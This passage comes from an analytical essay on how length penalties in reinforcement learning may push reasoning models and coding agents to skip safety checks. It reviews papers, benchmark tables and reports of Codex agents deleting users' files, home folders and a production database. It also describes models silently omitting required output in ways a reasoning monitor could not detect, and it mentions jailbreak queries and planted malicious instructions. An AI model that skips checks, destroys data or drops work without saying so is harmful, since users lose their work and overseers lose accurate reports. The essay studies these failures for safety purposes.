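A correct answer of 15,000 tokens loses 0.5 if all eight attempts succeeded, but only 0.125 if two did. A wrong answer of that length loses the full 0.5 however many attempts succeeded. An unfinished answer that reaches the limit also takes the full penalty.

Pardinas and colleagues compared this adjusted penalty with a fixed one, using the same data and training settings. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, accuracy was 78.3% with the adjusted penalty and 71.7% with the fixed one, while token use was only 2% higher. On programming problems, the adjusted penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 points and token use by 6%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a few of them can change the result. On the six that the fixed-penalty model rarely solved, accuracy rose from 10% to 22% and the answers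 became longer, as intended. On the 19 that it nearly always solved, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. Regression to the mean may explain part of both changes, because the researchers grouped the problems by the fixed-penalty model's results.

A length penalty can also relax on hard problems without measuring difficulty. Arora and Zanette's formula contains no solve rate, yet their 7-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, 37% fewer on MATH500 and 65% fewer on the easy GSM8K problems. These figures come from a revised version of the paper; the first version gave the same saving on AIME but smaller ones on the other two tests. They suggest that the lengths of correct answers vary more, relative to their size, on easy problems, where models waste more tokens. Accuracy fell most on AIME, the hardest test, by 3.3 points, compared with 2.2 on MATH500 and 1.7 on GSM8K.

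A stronger penalty reverses that order. In the first version of the paper, Arora and Zanette also report that with *α* at 0.4, the average answer to a GSM8K problem shrank from 1,626 tokens to 106, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 82.3%. On the AIME, tokens fell by only a quarter and accuracy by about four points. A length penalty therefore removes the largest share of reasoning on easy problems, and a strong enough penalty removes reasoning that the model needed. An agent's routine jobs would probably be its easy problems.

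### Letting average length set the price

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, start from a budget instead of a price. The developer chooses an average length *B*, and training seeks the highest task reward that keeps the model's average answer within it:

reward = task score − multiplier × excess

excess = (length − *B*) ÷ *B* for an answer longer than *B*, and 0 otherwise

After each batch, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

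new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average length ÷ *B* − 1)

If the budget is 2,000 tokens, the batch averages 3,000 and the step size is 0.002, the multiplier rises by 0.001. It keeps rising while the average is over budget and falls when the average is under budget, stopping at zero. At zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning with no length penalty.

The algorithm also caps the multiplier so that a long correct answer always beats a wrong one. With a 2,000-token budget and a maximum length of 4,000, a cap of 1 is enough. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that ignoring length below the budget lowers task reward by at most the budget divided by the maximum length, compared with the best model that meets the budget. In this example the bound is 0.5, which they call conservative, and it is too loose to rule out losing a check that prevents one failure in 1,000.

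They also tried a version without the exemption, which penalized every token even below the budget. Answers collapsed early in training to extremely short, degenerate text, and the task reward dropped drastically. That version is closest to the per-token penalty in the worked example, and its failure suggests why developers who publish their penalties often include a threshold.

### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

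| Penalty | Model and test | Reduction in tokens | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 16% | −3.3 |
| | same model, MATH500 | 37% | −2.2 |
| | same model, GSM8K | 65% | −1.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, logic puzzles | 40% (average during training) | +14 |
| Pardinas and colleagues | 15 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 32% | +5.0 |
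| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, average of four mathematics tests | 52% | −0.8 |
| | another model of that size, same tests | 71% | −2.1 |

The rows can't be used to rank the penalties because the papers use different baselines. Yuan and colleagues compare their model with one trained the same way but without a length penalty. The other papers compare the model before and after training, so their results also include the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning. For instance, Pardinas and colleagues' five-point gain includes whatever the model learned from five kinds of training task.

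Some of the savings would have occurred without a penalty. Liu, Zhao and colleagues also trained the first of their two models with ordinary GRPO. That version used 33% fewer tokens and lost 2.7 points, probably because training cut off answers at about 4,000 tokens.

The papers also report different results for the same method. When Yuan and colleagues ran Arora and Zanette's penalty in one of their mathematics set-ups, average accuracy was 35.5%, compared with 47.2% without a penalty. In *LACONIC*, the same penalty lowered accuracy by about four points. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so neither result settles how good the penalty is. But the results suggest that a penalty that is nearly harmless in one training set-up can be damaging in another.

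Arora and Zanette also tried a simpler method, training their model to imitate its own shortest correct answers. Even in mathematics, a short answer that happened to be right is a poor example to follow on other problems. In the first version of the paper, this training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 56% to 20%.

### When length and correctness share an advantage

Part of the damage comes from how the algorithm turns mixed rewards into advantages. In the worked example, group standardisation made the size of the token cost irrelevant whenever every episode succeeded. Arora and Zanette find the same for their own reward: if all answers are correct and their rewards spread evenly over the available range, the shortest answer gets an advantage of √3 (about 1.73) for any positive *α*. They tested this by training with and without division by the standard deviation, at a mild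 *α* of 0.05. With the division, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply.

*DLER* attributes much of the lost accuracy to the optimisation rather than the penalty. Its own penalty is very crude. The training software cuts off any answer that reaches a fixed length, and an answer without a conclusion fails. According to *DLER*, advantages calculated group by group are badly biased with this penalty, so it uses a single denominator for the whole batch.

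Peng and colleagues find another fault, this one in the baseline. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, with length penalties of 0.1 and 0.3, and the six wrong answers have no penalty. The average length penalty in the group is 0.05. Both correct answers have larger penalties than that, so the length part of the advantage is negative even for the shorter one. The effect is strongest on hard problems, where most attempts fail. *Think Dense, Not Long* therefore compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers.

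That fix protects correct answers when failures are common. It doesn't help the agent that deletes files, because nearly all of its episodes succeed and the ones that include a check are still longer.

### The file-deletion check under each formula

None of the four papers in the table trained or tested an agent that could do irreversible damage, and neither did *DLER* or *Think Dense, Not Long*. The tests cover mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and programming. Pardinas and colleagues did train on function calls, which are requests a model writes to another program, but the grader only compared each request with permitted values. The results below are therefore inferences from the formulas.

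Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and any failure, including an accident, earns 0. Half the episodes include a 500-token check, and the episodes are otherwise the same length. The algorithm does not rescale rewards.

| Penalty | Setting | Reward lost by checking | Harm rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | *α* of 0.1 | 0.046 | about 1 in 21 |
| Yuan and colleagues | length reward at full weight | 1 | 2 in 3 |
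| Pardinas and colleagues | episode already at 14,000 tokens | 0.25 if all attempts succeed | about 2 in 9 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | episode already at its 2,000-token budget, multiplier of 0.3 | 0.075 | about 1 in 13 |

At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, skipping the check earns more under all four penalties. The lazy penalty looks worst because, once the gap between the shortest and longest correct answers exceeds the tolerance, it scales that gap to a full point, however few tokens it is. In a real group, other parts of the episode vary in length too, which reduces the penalty for a check. If the longest correct episode were 5,000 tokens longer than the shortest, the lazy penalty would subtract only 0.1 for 500 extra tokens. If length had a standard deviation of about 2,000 tokens, Arora and Zanette's penalty would subtract about 0.006 for the same 500 tokens, and checking would earn more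 than skipping at harm rates above roughly 1 in 150.

Length exemptions can spare a check from any penalty. Under the lazy penalty, a 150-token check is not penalized if the rest of the episode is as short as the shortest success in the group. Apriel-Reasoner's penalty does not apply to any checks within an agent's first 14,000 tokens. But both exemptions depend on the length of the episode, regardless of how dangerous the next command is.

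Restricting the penalty to correct answers offers no such protection. It lowers the reward of an episode that checked and succeeded, while an episode that skipped the check and destroyed the photographs is not penalised for its length. Penalising failures for length as well, as Pardinas and colleagues and Liu, Zhao and colleagues do, hardly changes the comparison, because the harmful episode was short and already scores 0. But if the grader misses the damage, the harmful episode counts as a short correct one and receives the highest reward available.

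The lazy penalty's accuracy condition doesn't help either. If the agent stopped checking entirely, its success rate would fall from 100% to 99.9%. The tolerance in the logic runs is five percentage points, so the penalty would stay on.

With *LACONIC*, the length penalty on a check depends on the length of everything else in training. If a developer adds long mathematics problems to the mixture, the average length rises and so does the multiplier, which increases the penalty for a check before deletion in any episode over the budget. A generous budget lowers the multiplier, possibly to zero. If a check takes an episode from 2,000 to 2,500 tokens and prevents one failure in 1,000, the multiplier would have to stay below 0.004 for the check to be worth making. *LACONIC* also applies group standardisation, so when every episode in a group succeeds, any multiplier above zero produces the same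 advantages. The pressure to skip the check therefore persists until the multiplier reaches exactly zero.

### Why solve rate is a poor guide to stakes

Of these penalties, Apriel-Reasoner's is the most direct attempt to allow more reasoning on tasks that need it. However, a solve rate measures only how often the agent fails, and the value of a check also depends on how bad the failure is.

If an agent frees the disk safely 999 times in 1,000, the solve rate is 0.999 and the formula reduces the penalty by one part in 1,000. In practice, the penalty usually isn't reduced at all, because with eight attempts per task and no checks, 99.2% of groups contain no accident and have a measured solve rate of exactly 1. The penalty falls only in groups where an accident has already happened. Nearly all of these groups contain just one accident, which reduces the penalty on the seven successful episodes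 by an eighth.

The full formula raises the solve rate to a power, and Pardinas and colleagues tried 0.5 and 1. A higher power reduces the length penalty more, but halving the penalty at a solve rate of 0.999 would take a power of about 693. At that power, a problem that the agent solves seven times out of eight would have practically no length penalty. More attempts per task would measure the solve rate more precisely, but the formula would still lack information about the size of the loss.

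Two jobs can have the same solve rate and very different stakes. An agent might succeed 999 times in 1,000 at clearing either a disposable test machine or a company's only database server. A failure on the test machine means running the job again, while a failure on the server loses the company's records. A competition problem that the model fails seven times out of eight gets almost the largest reduction in length penalty, though those failures harm nobody.

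Solve rate and stakes are somewhat related. Long, unfamiliar tasks give an agent more opportunities for every kind of mistake, including dangerous ones, and often have low solve rates. A careless habit that causes frequent visible failures also lowers the solve rate and so relaxes the length penalty. Solve rate is the weakest guide to stakes on routine work where failure is rare but severe, as in the deletion example. To cover such work, a developer would need to estimate the possible loss separately or exempt the tokens spent on inspection before certain commands. The exemption would require someone to specify those commands, as Li and Shi did for their penalty on destructive ones.

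### What the designers can say in reply

Most of what these penalties remove seems to be waste. Before training, Arora and Zanette's model answered "How much is 1+1?" with more than a page of reasoning that considered apples, fingers, binary numbers, set theory and the programming language Python. After training, it answered in a few sentences. *Sample More to Think Less*, from Microsoft Research, describes many tokens in long answers as "filler". To shorten answers in use, its method makes more attempts at each problem during training and learns only from the shortest ones or those with the highest reward per token. Selecting the shortest removed 46% to 71% of the extra length that GRPO added, while maintaining accuracy.

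Pardinas and colleagues examined what Apriel-Reasoner had cut from its reasoning. On AIME problems, it took about as many steps as the model it was trained from, but used roughly 35% fewer tokens per step in correct answers. The share of steps that only repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% to 14.2%, while the share devoted to verification rose slightly. Another language model classified the steps, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the length penalty from that of the rest of training. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a model trained to be brief will always cut its checks first.

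*ShorterBetter* (Yi, 2025) reports that training shortened answers by 50% to 80% while maintaining accuracy, and lists "excessive self-verification" among the things it reduced. Those checks were probably unnecessary for the problems in the test. But a check that prevents one disaster in 1,000 would look just as unnecessary on a test of a few hundred problems, because removing it would lower the expected score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

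The designers also argue that shorter answers reduce the computing needed for training. Yuan and colleagues reduced the average answer during training on logic puzzles from 1,477 tokens to 889. If computing is proportional to tokens, the same budget then allows 1.66 times as many episodes, so a run of 10,240 episodes could become one of about 17,000. A saving of this size could matter, because in the worked example with a harm penalty of 100, it took about 16,000 episodes without a check before the benefit of checking could be distinguished from chance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured a smaller gain in practice, with training steps 19% faster although answers were much shorter.

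The extra episodes help only if some of them contain accidents and the grader penalises those accidents heavily enough.

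## What a length penalty did to checking in small reasoning models

In February and March 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics with a length penalty and then looked for side effects on other kinds of work. They trained it on 2,400 prompts with eight episodes each, using Arora and Zanette's penalty, which reduces reward for length only when the answer is correct. Their algorithm did not divide advantages by the spread of the group, the step that discouraged checking most in the worked example. After 100 training steps with *α* at 0.4, the model did about as well on the 2025 AIME as it had before training.

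### Reading by the paragraph

The researchers then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model answered correctly in 94% of runs, by reciting the text and checking each word. After training, it answered correctly in 84%. In half of the wrong runs, it went through the text a paragraph at a time and concluded there were no errors.

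In 100 runs each, the trained model gave 16 wrong answers and the original model gave 6. Eight of the 16 came from reading by the paragraph, and the other eight are close to the original six, so the change of method probably explains most of the rise. The trained model went back to checking every word when the researchers prompted it to think step by step, so it could still do the careful check but did so less reliably without that prompt.

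The model picked its method at the start of its reasoning, before it had examined any of the words. The penalty therefore affected which method the model chose, not just how long it spent checking. An agent makes a similar choice when it decides to delete a folder without first listing its contents.

The habit also carried over to proofreading, which training neither rewarded nor penalised. In the mathematics problems, a shortcut that led to a wrong answer earned nothing, so the grader offered some protection against careless work. Proofreading had no such protection, and the model became less careful at it, which a developer who tested only on mathematics would have missed.

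However, this evidence is weak. A drop of 10 points over 100 runs is about 2.3 standard deviations, and it comes from one of several tests the researchers tried, which used one text with one error. They also compared the penalised model with the model before any reinforcement learning, so the mathematics training itself may have caused part of the drop. A model trained for the same 100 steps without a penalty would have been a better comparison.

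### Code that stops early

A second test included that comparison. The Aider refactoring benchmark gives a model a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. The model has to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used the old method, and return the whole program. The researchers ran each task 50 times with three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and their most compressed version, trained for 100 steps with *α* at 0.4 and another 60 at 0.6.

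On two tasks, the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been. In both programs, nothing after that point needed changing. The researchers then reordered the methods so that a later one needed an edit, and performance recovered fully. They concluded that the model had made every change that mattered and skipped only the copying.

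That reading is fair, and it counts against the idea that a length penalty makes a model careless about everything. But the request was for the full program. If a user or an agent had overwritten the original file with the model's answer, the missing methods would have been lost. The model saved tokens by omitting the part that looked routine, and whether that was safe depended on how the output was used.

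The researchers also asked another language model to predict the omissions from the reasoning, but it couldn't because the reasoning didn't mention them. A developer who monitors an agent's reasoning to catch skipped work would have the same difficulty.

### The researchers' own verdict

The two researchers found no side effect that they considered very concerning, and most of their other results support that judgment. On 100 real user requests, the penalised model's answers were about as confused, hostile, incomplete and prone to fabrication as those of a model trained without a penalty. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, the penalised model refused more curtly but complied at nearly the same rate overall. When it followed a hint planted in a multiple-choice question, the penalised model was more likely to acknowledge in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint. Arora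 and Zanette had reported the opposite using a keyword search.

The researchers also counted how often the model wrote "wait", a rough sign that it was reconsidering a step. The count per token fell during the mathematics training. For a given problem, the longest correct answer usually contained more uses of "wait" per token than the shortest, so penalising length also discouraged reconsidering. But in the multiple-choice answers that followed a hint, the penalised model wrote "wait" about as often per token as a model trained without the penalty.

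The tests used only small models, and none involved an agent that could do damage. The researchers cut output to about 15% of its original length and could not shorten it further, so stronger compression might have had different effects.

Larger studies confirm that models trained to be brief on some tasks also become briefer on others. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, 2026) reports that a learned preference for short answers generalises across subjects and levels of difficulty in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give shorter answers in mathematics also gave answers 22% to 35% shorter in programming, logic, general knowledge and instruction-following, and its scores on those subjects changed little or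 rose. Both studies measured length and accuracy but did not count checks.

### When every answer has a safety score

Training in the spelling experiment never scored the kind of care that the model lost. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, by contrast, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored every answer for safety during training, so safety feedback was frequent rather than rare. They started from L1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. To each prompt from a safety dataset they added the instruction "Think for n tokens", with n drawn at random between 0 and 4,000. The reward combined a length penalty with a safety score from Llama-Guard-3, a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. They trained for 300 steps and did the same with an 8-billion-parameter version.

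Balaji and colleagues tested the models on 60 "jailbreak" queries, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, and asked for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens of reasoning. The safety training made the models safer than the original L1, but they still gave fewer safe answers when they reasoned briefly. At 512 tokens, 40% of answers were safe.

Much of the paper is about quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. With 4-bit weights, the share of safe answers at 512 tokens fell from 40% to 10%. With 8-bit weights, it was only 3 to 7 points lower than at full precision. The 8-bit version of the small model, reasoning for 2,048 tokens, came within 1.4 points of the safety of the full-precision version at 1,024 tokens. These figures imply that doubling the reasoning from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised the small model's share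 of safe answers by roughly 2 to 6 points, or between one and four of the 60 queries.

So some safety was lost when reasoning was shortened, even though harm was scored in every episode, which means rare penalties can't explain the loss. A small model may need some length to recognise a disguised request, in which case no reward could make very short reasoning equally safe. The models may also have had too little practice at short reasoning, because lengths were drawn evenly up to 4,000 tokens and only about one training prompt in eight asked for 512 or fewer.

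The length penalty also differs from a token cost because it trained the model to match the length requested in the prompt, so the model gained nothing by thinking less than that. Balaji and colleagues therefore measured how safe a model is when it reasons briefly, and their design can't show whether a token cost would teach it to reason too briefly.

### Agents that pay for tokens and answer for safety

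No experiment has turned up that trains the same tool-using agent with and without a token cost and then compares skipped checks or unsafe actions. The nearest is MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, describe an agent that makes a plan, may write an explicit safety check between special tags, and then either acts or refuses. The agent decides for itself whether to write the check. Its reward is:

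reward = safety judgement (0 to 3) + format score (0 to 2) − length penalty

length penalty = (tokens in the turn − 400) ÷ 400, or 0 for a turn of 400 tokens or fewer

For the safety judgement, the agent attempts each task four times, and another language model, GPT-4o, compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each win scores 1 and each tie 0.5. GPT-4o is given the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so an attempt that included a check can win even if the attempt without one did no harm. An ordinary grader in the deletion example could not give credit for the check in this case.

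Agarwal and colleagues trained three models and tested them on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks, each paired with a harmless one of similar difficulty:

| Model | Tokens per turn on harmful tasks | Tokens per turn in explicit checks, same tasks | Turns with an explicit check after training | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 → 188 | 17 → 37 | 72% | 0.18 → 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | 226 → 180 | 57 → 81 | 30.5% | 0.06 → 0.09 |
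| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 983 → 258 | 88 → 0 | 0.1% | 0.09 → 0.08 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking was the only model that began with an average turn above 400 tokens, and the only one that stopped writing explicit checks. The other two could usually check without a penalty, and both wrote longer checks on harmful tasks. This pattern matches the claim about dense token costs. In a turn already over the threshold, an 88-token check reduced the reward by 0.22, so to break even it had to raise the agent's chance of winning each of its three comparisons by about 7 percentage points. When the judge rated all the attempts equal, only length and formatting could make their rewards differ.

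But harm did not rise when the explicit checks disappeared. The model also followed malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt less often, in 29% of cases, down from 46%. This may be because it moved its safety reasoning into the plan, which still averaged 187 tokens per turn. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing checks to the model's rigid reasoning. They report no harm scores for a version trained without the length penalty, so the penalty's effect on safety remains unknown.

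A low harm score can also mean that a model has become less capable. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined methods that make models more efficient and found that apparent safety gains came largely from reduced performance. Qwen3-4B-Thinking doesn't seem to have become less capable, since it completed 85% of harmless tasks on another benchmark after training, up from 44%.

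The kind of harm probably matters more. In AgentHarm the danger is usually visible in the request, such as an instruction to post a fake video of politicians as real, and an agent can recognise it with a sentence of reasoning. In the deletion example the request is innocent, and the agent can find the danger only by looking in the folder. The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is encouraging about the first kind of harm but is little evidence about the second.

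Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B without a separate check, using only a general planning block. This agent refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the agent with the check, and its harm score was 0.12 rather than 0.09. It followed more of the malicious instructions planted in prompts (49% against 42%) but fewer of those hidden in tool results (24% against 33%). Removing the check made the agent less safe on most measures, but the researchers removed it by design, and a token cost played no part.

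### Shorter work by coding agents

Experiments on coding agents have applied token costs to much longer tasks, but they measure only whether the final program passes its tests. Li, Duo and colleagues penalised length only on tasks where all of a model's attempts succeeded, and only for answers longer than the median. They first trained a model with 309 billion parameters to shorten its work on mathematics, logic and programming problems without tools. As a coding agent, the model then finished in 96 rounds instead of 110, and its success rate fell from 73.4% to 72.3%. When they applied the penalty directly to coding tasks, the agent used 67% fewer tokens and half as many rounds, and its success rate was 70.3% instead of 72.1%.

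On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a loss of 1.8 points is nine tasks, which could be chance. Li, Duo and colleagues did not classify the 50 missing rounds, which may have been waste or may have included inspections that seldom affect the tests. Their condition for applying the penalty would protect against rare harm as little as Apriel-Reasoner's solve rate does, because almost every group is free of accidents and the penalty would nearly always be on. They also found that compressing for too long always made the model collapse into giving immediate wrong answers with no reasoning, so they recommend stopping early.

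A token cost can do visible damage sooner than that. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent with a method called HERO and tested it on the same benchmark:

| Training | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| GRPO, no token cost | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| GRPO with Arora and Zanette's penalty | 37.4% | 6.4 million |
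| HERO without its safeguards | 29.2% | 2.1 million |
| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million |

HERO has two safeguards. The token cost starts only when more than 60% of the attempts at a task succeed, and a successful attempt never receives a negative advantage. Without these safeguards, the agent was worse after training than before. Here the work the agent dropped mattered often enough to affect the test results, and the safeguards restored it.

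Neither safeguard would do as much to protect a check before a deletion. Nearly every attempt succeeds, so the token cost applies in full. Suppose 8 of 16 successful episodes include a check, and the cost gives these an advantage of −0.3 and the others +0.3. HERO raises the −0.3 to zero but leaves the +0.3, which still makes episodes without a check more probable and those with one less so. This halves the pressure to skip the check. HERO also penalises turns where the model's tokens were highly predictable, because such turns more often contained repeated commands, errors or excessive reading. Listing a folder before deleting it may be just as predictable, and so be penalised too.

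Training is more likely to preserve checks that improve test results. *CodeMidas* (2026) measured how a coding agent tested its own work by counting the different commands it ran after editing a program. The average rose from 2.03 to 2.53 during training. For the same task and stage of training, the pass rate was 4.2 percentage points higher when the agent wrote and ran its own checks. If the checks caused that difference, and a pass earned a reward of 1, making them would increase the expected net reward as long as their token cost was below 0.042. The check in the deletion example has a token cost of 0.05 and does not raise the pass rate in an ordinary run.

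The effect of a length penalty on checking depends largely on which tokens are penalized. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), the penalty for a coding agent applies to long individual turns, so a brief inspection in its own turn incurs little or no penalty. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a penalty of 0.1 for an agent that stops before making a minimum number of tool calls. This discourages giving up early, but any call counts towards the minimum, whether or not it checks anything. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. An agent that inspects files through a tool would then lose its means of checking.

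Rewarding the check itself would address the problem more directly. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains agents to judge whether submitted programs are correct. In its training data, 85% of the programs fail, so an agent rewarded only for the verdict can answer "fail" most of the time without running anything. The paper therefore gives partial rewards for evidence that a computer can verify by running it. The agent that frees disk space would have an even stronger incentive to skip checks, because 99.9% of unchecked deletions are harmless.

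*ReGRPO* (2026) penalizes deliberation, but only after an action fails. If the agent's first action succeeds, the episode ends. Otherwise, the agent can write a reflection and try again, with a penalty proportional to the reflection's length. This is a sensible way to save tokens when a failed action can be repeated. But deleting the wrong folder may register as a success, and trying again after someone notices the mistake can't restore the files.

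## Data loss in OpenAI's coding agents

In July 2026, several people complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had deleted files they wanted to keep. By then, OpenAI had been training Codex models against a different kind of data loss for at least half a year, by making a rare and dangerous situation common in training. This is the same remedy that came out of the worked example, and the Codex case shows how it works in a commercial product. The case is also relevant to the claim about token costs, though mostly as a reason not to apply that claim too readily.

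### A simulated user who interferes

People often keep working in a folder while a coding agent is working there. If someone changes a file during the agent's task, the agent finds text it didn't write. It may then undo the change, for instance by restoring the last committed version, and the user loses any uncommitted work.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex, reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during an episode. OpenAI also warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run dangerous commands. To train GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI had another model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model,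 for which OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the agent would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

Simulating the user lets a developer oversample a rare event. Real users seldom edit a file at the wrong moment, but a simulated user can do it as often as the developer likes. OpenAI gives neither the natural frequency of such conflicts nor the share of training episodes that contained one, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a conflicting edit occurs in 1 task out of 200, and an agent that doesn't check for recent changes overwrites the edit in a fifth of those tasks. The agent then does damage in 1 episode out of 1,000, the same rate as in the worked example, and only 0.8% of groups with eight careless episodes contain any damage. If the simulated user makes a conflicting edit in every episode, the same agent does damage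 in a fifth of them, and 83% of such groups contain at least one case. A harm rate of 20% is also above the rate of about 16% at which group standardisation stopped favouring agents that skip the check in the worked example.

The simulated user also lets the grader detect the damage, because the training software has a record of that user's edits and can compare them with the files at the end to score the loss.

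OpenAI describes the score as a reward for good behaviour, not a penalty for bad. In a group-based algorithm such as GRPO, this makes no difference. Adding 1 to every episode that keeps the edits produces the same advantages as subtracting 1 from every episode that reverts them, because the two schemes differ by a constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. (OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used.)

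The reward depends on what happens to the edits, regardless of whether the agent looked at them first. An agent could therefore earn it without deliberating, by never running the commands that restore old versions. It could also earn it by not changing the files it was supposed to change. Li and Shi's agents took that approach when their only incentive was to avoid violations, and they completed no tasks.

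### Keeping the edits and finishing the task

OpenAI built the destructive-actions evaluation to go with the training. The agent gets a challenging task in a folder where the testers have planted a user's changes to get in its way. One score measures how often the agent leaves those changes intact. The other counts only runs in which it also completes the task correctly, so an agent that changed nothing would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

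OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both scores for GPT-5.5 and for the three models of the GPT-5.6 family, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. The last column is a calculation from the other two, on the assumption that the scores are shares of test runs:

| Model | Changes left intact | Changes left intact and task correct | Share of intact runs that were also correct |
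|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

OpenAI accurately describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's and notes that the two models tie on the combined measure. But Sol overwrote a user's work in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, an increase of about two-fifths. The combined measure doesn't reflect this difference because it gives a run zero whether it fails harmlessly or destroys a user's work. Both models failed in 56% of runs, but destructive runs made up a larger share of Sol's failures. Apriel-Reasoner's solve rate also didn't distinguish harmless failures from serious ones.

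The gap may be partly chance. OpenAI doesn't state the number of runs, and a difference of 0.05 would equal two standard errors only with about 400 runs per model. The comparison may also be uneven. For earlier models, OpenAI relied on extra instructions to be cautious, both in the evaluation and in the product. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even when those instructions were absent, because it wanted the models to work more independently. It doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions when it scored 0.88.

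The testers place the changes where they will cause trouble, so 17% is not an estimate of how often Sol overwrites work in ordinary use. The scores also can't show how much of the models' caution comes from the simulated user, because all four models are recent.

### Drives, databases and a home folder

Codex models that had trained with the simulated user still lost data in other ways. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a Reddit user who wanted to clear out temporary Python folders. A misplaced backslash in the agent's script erased the whole drive. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, posted on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking a Codex agent running GPT-5.4 to delete unneeded files from a project and losing 700 gigabytes from the laptop's main drive. Both stories rest on the users' own accounts.

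OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. Within days, The Indian Express had collected three complaints posted about Sol in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases*. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, said he lost almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said he lost a production database, which holds a service's live data. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said he lost some files but had backups. The newspaper cautions that such posts are not statistically reliable evidence against the model.

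According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was using Ultra mode, in which Codex works with a high degree of autonomy. A sub-agent assigned to review work reportedly caused the deletion while cleaning up.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described what OpenAI found when it investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced the statement on his blog. The deletions most often happened when users ran Codex in full-access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to point a setting called HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

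HOME is a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, which contains documents, photographs and most other personal files. Programs also store their settings there. An agent that wants to try a program without disturbing those settings can temporarily point HOME at an empty folder, then delete that folder. But the new value may apply only to the first command. If the agent then tells the computer to delete whatever HOME refers to, the command deletes the user's real files. Sottiaux did not describe the error in this much detail, so this is only one way it could happen.

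By default, a sandbox would block a deletion of this kind. OpenAI says Codex normally runs commands on a user's own computer inside this sandbox, where it can change files only in the current project. Users can grant full access when a command won't work under those limits. A separate safeguard, automatic review, checks for high-risk actions and rejects them.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* paraphrases Sottiaux as attributing almost all the deletions to this combination of settings, but his own wording, "most commonly", allows for other causes. A mistake about a home folder would not easily explain the loss of Lemos's database, for example.

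### What training on one kind of harm leaves out

The deletions suggest that an agent can learn to respect a user's edits without becoming careful about deletion in general. They don't show that the conflicting-edits training failed. It may have worked well for conflicting edits, and OpenAI may have prevented many losses that nobody will hear about.

The two situations have little in common for the agent. A conflicting edit appears in the files as text the agent did not write, and training can teach the agent to stop when it sees one. Before the home folder disappeared, the files contained nothing unusual. The danger was in the agent's own command, and the agent could have found it by displaying the value of HOME before deleting anything. Training with a simulated user who edits files gives no practice in this kind of check.

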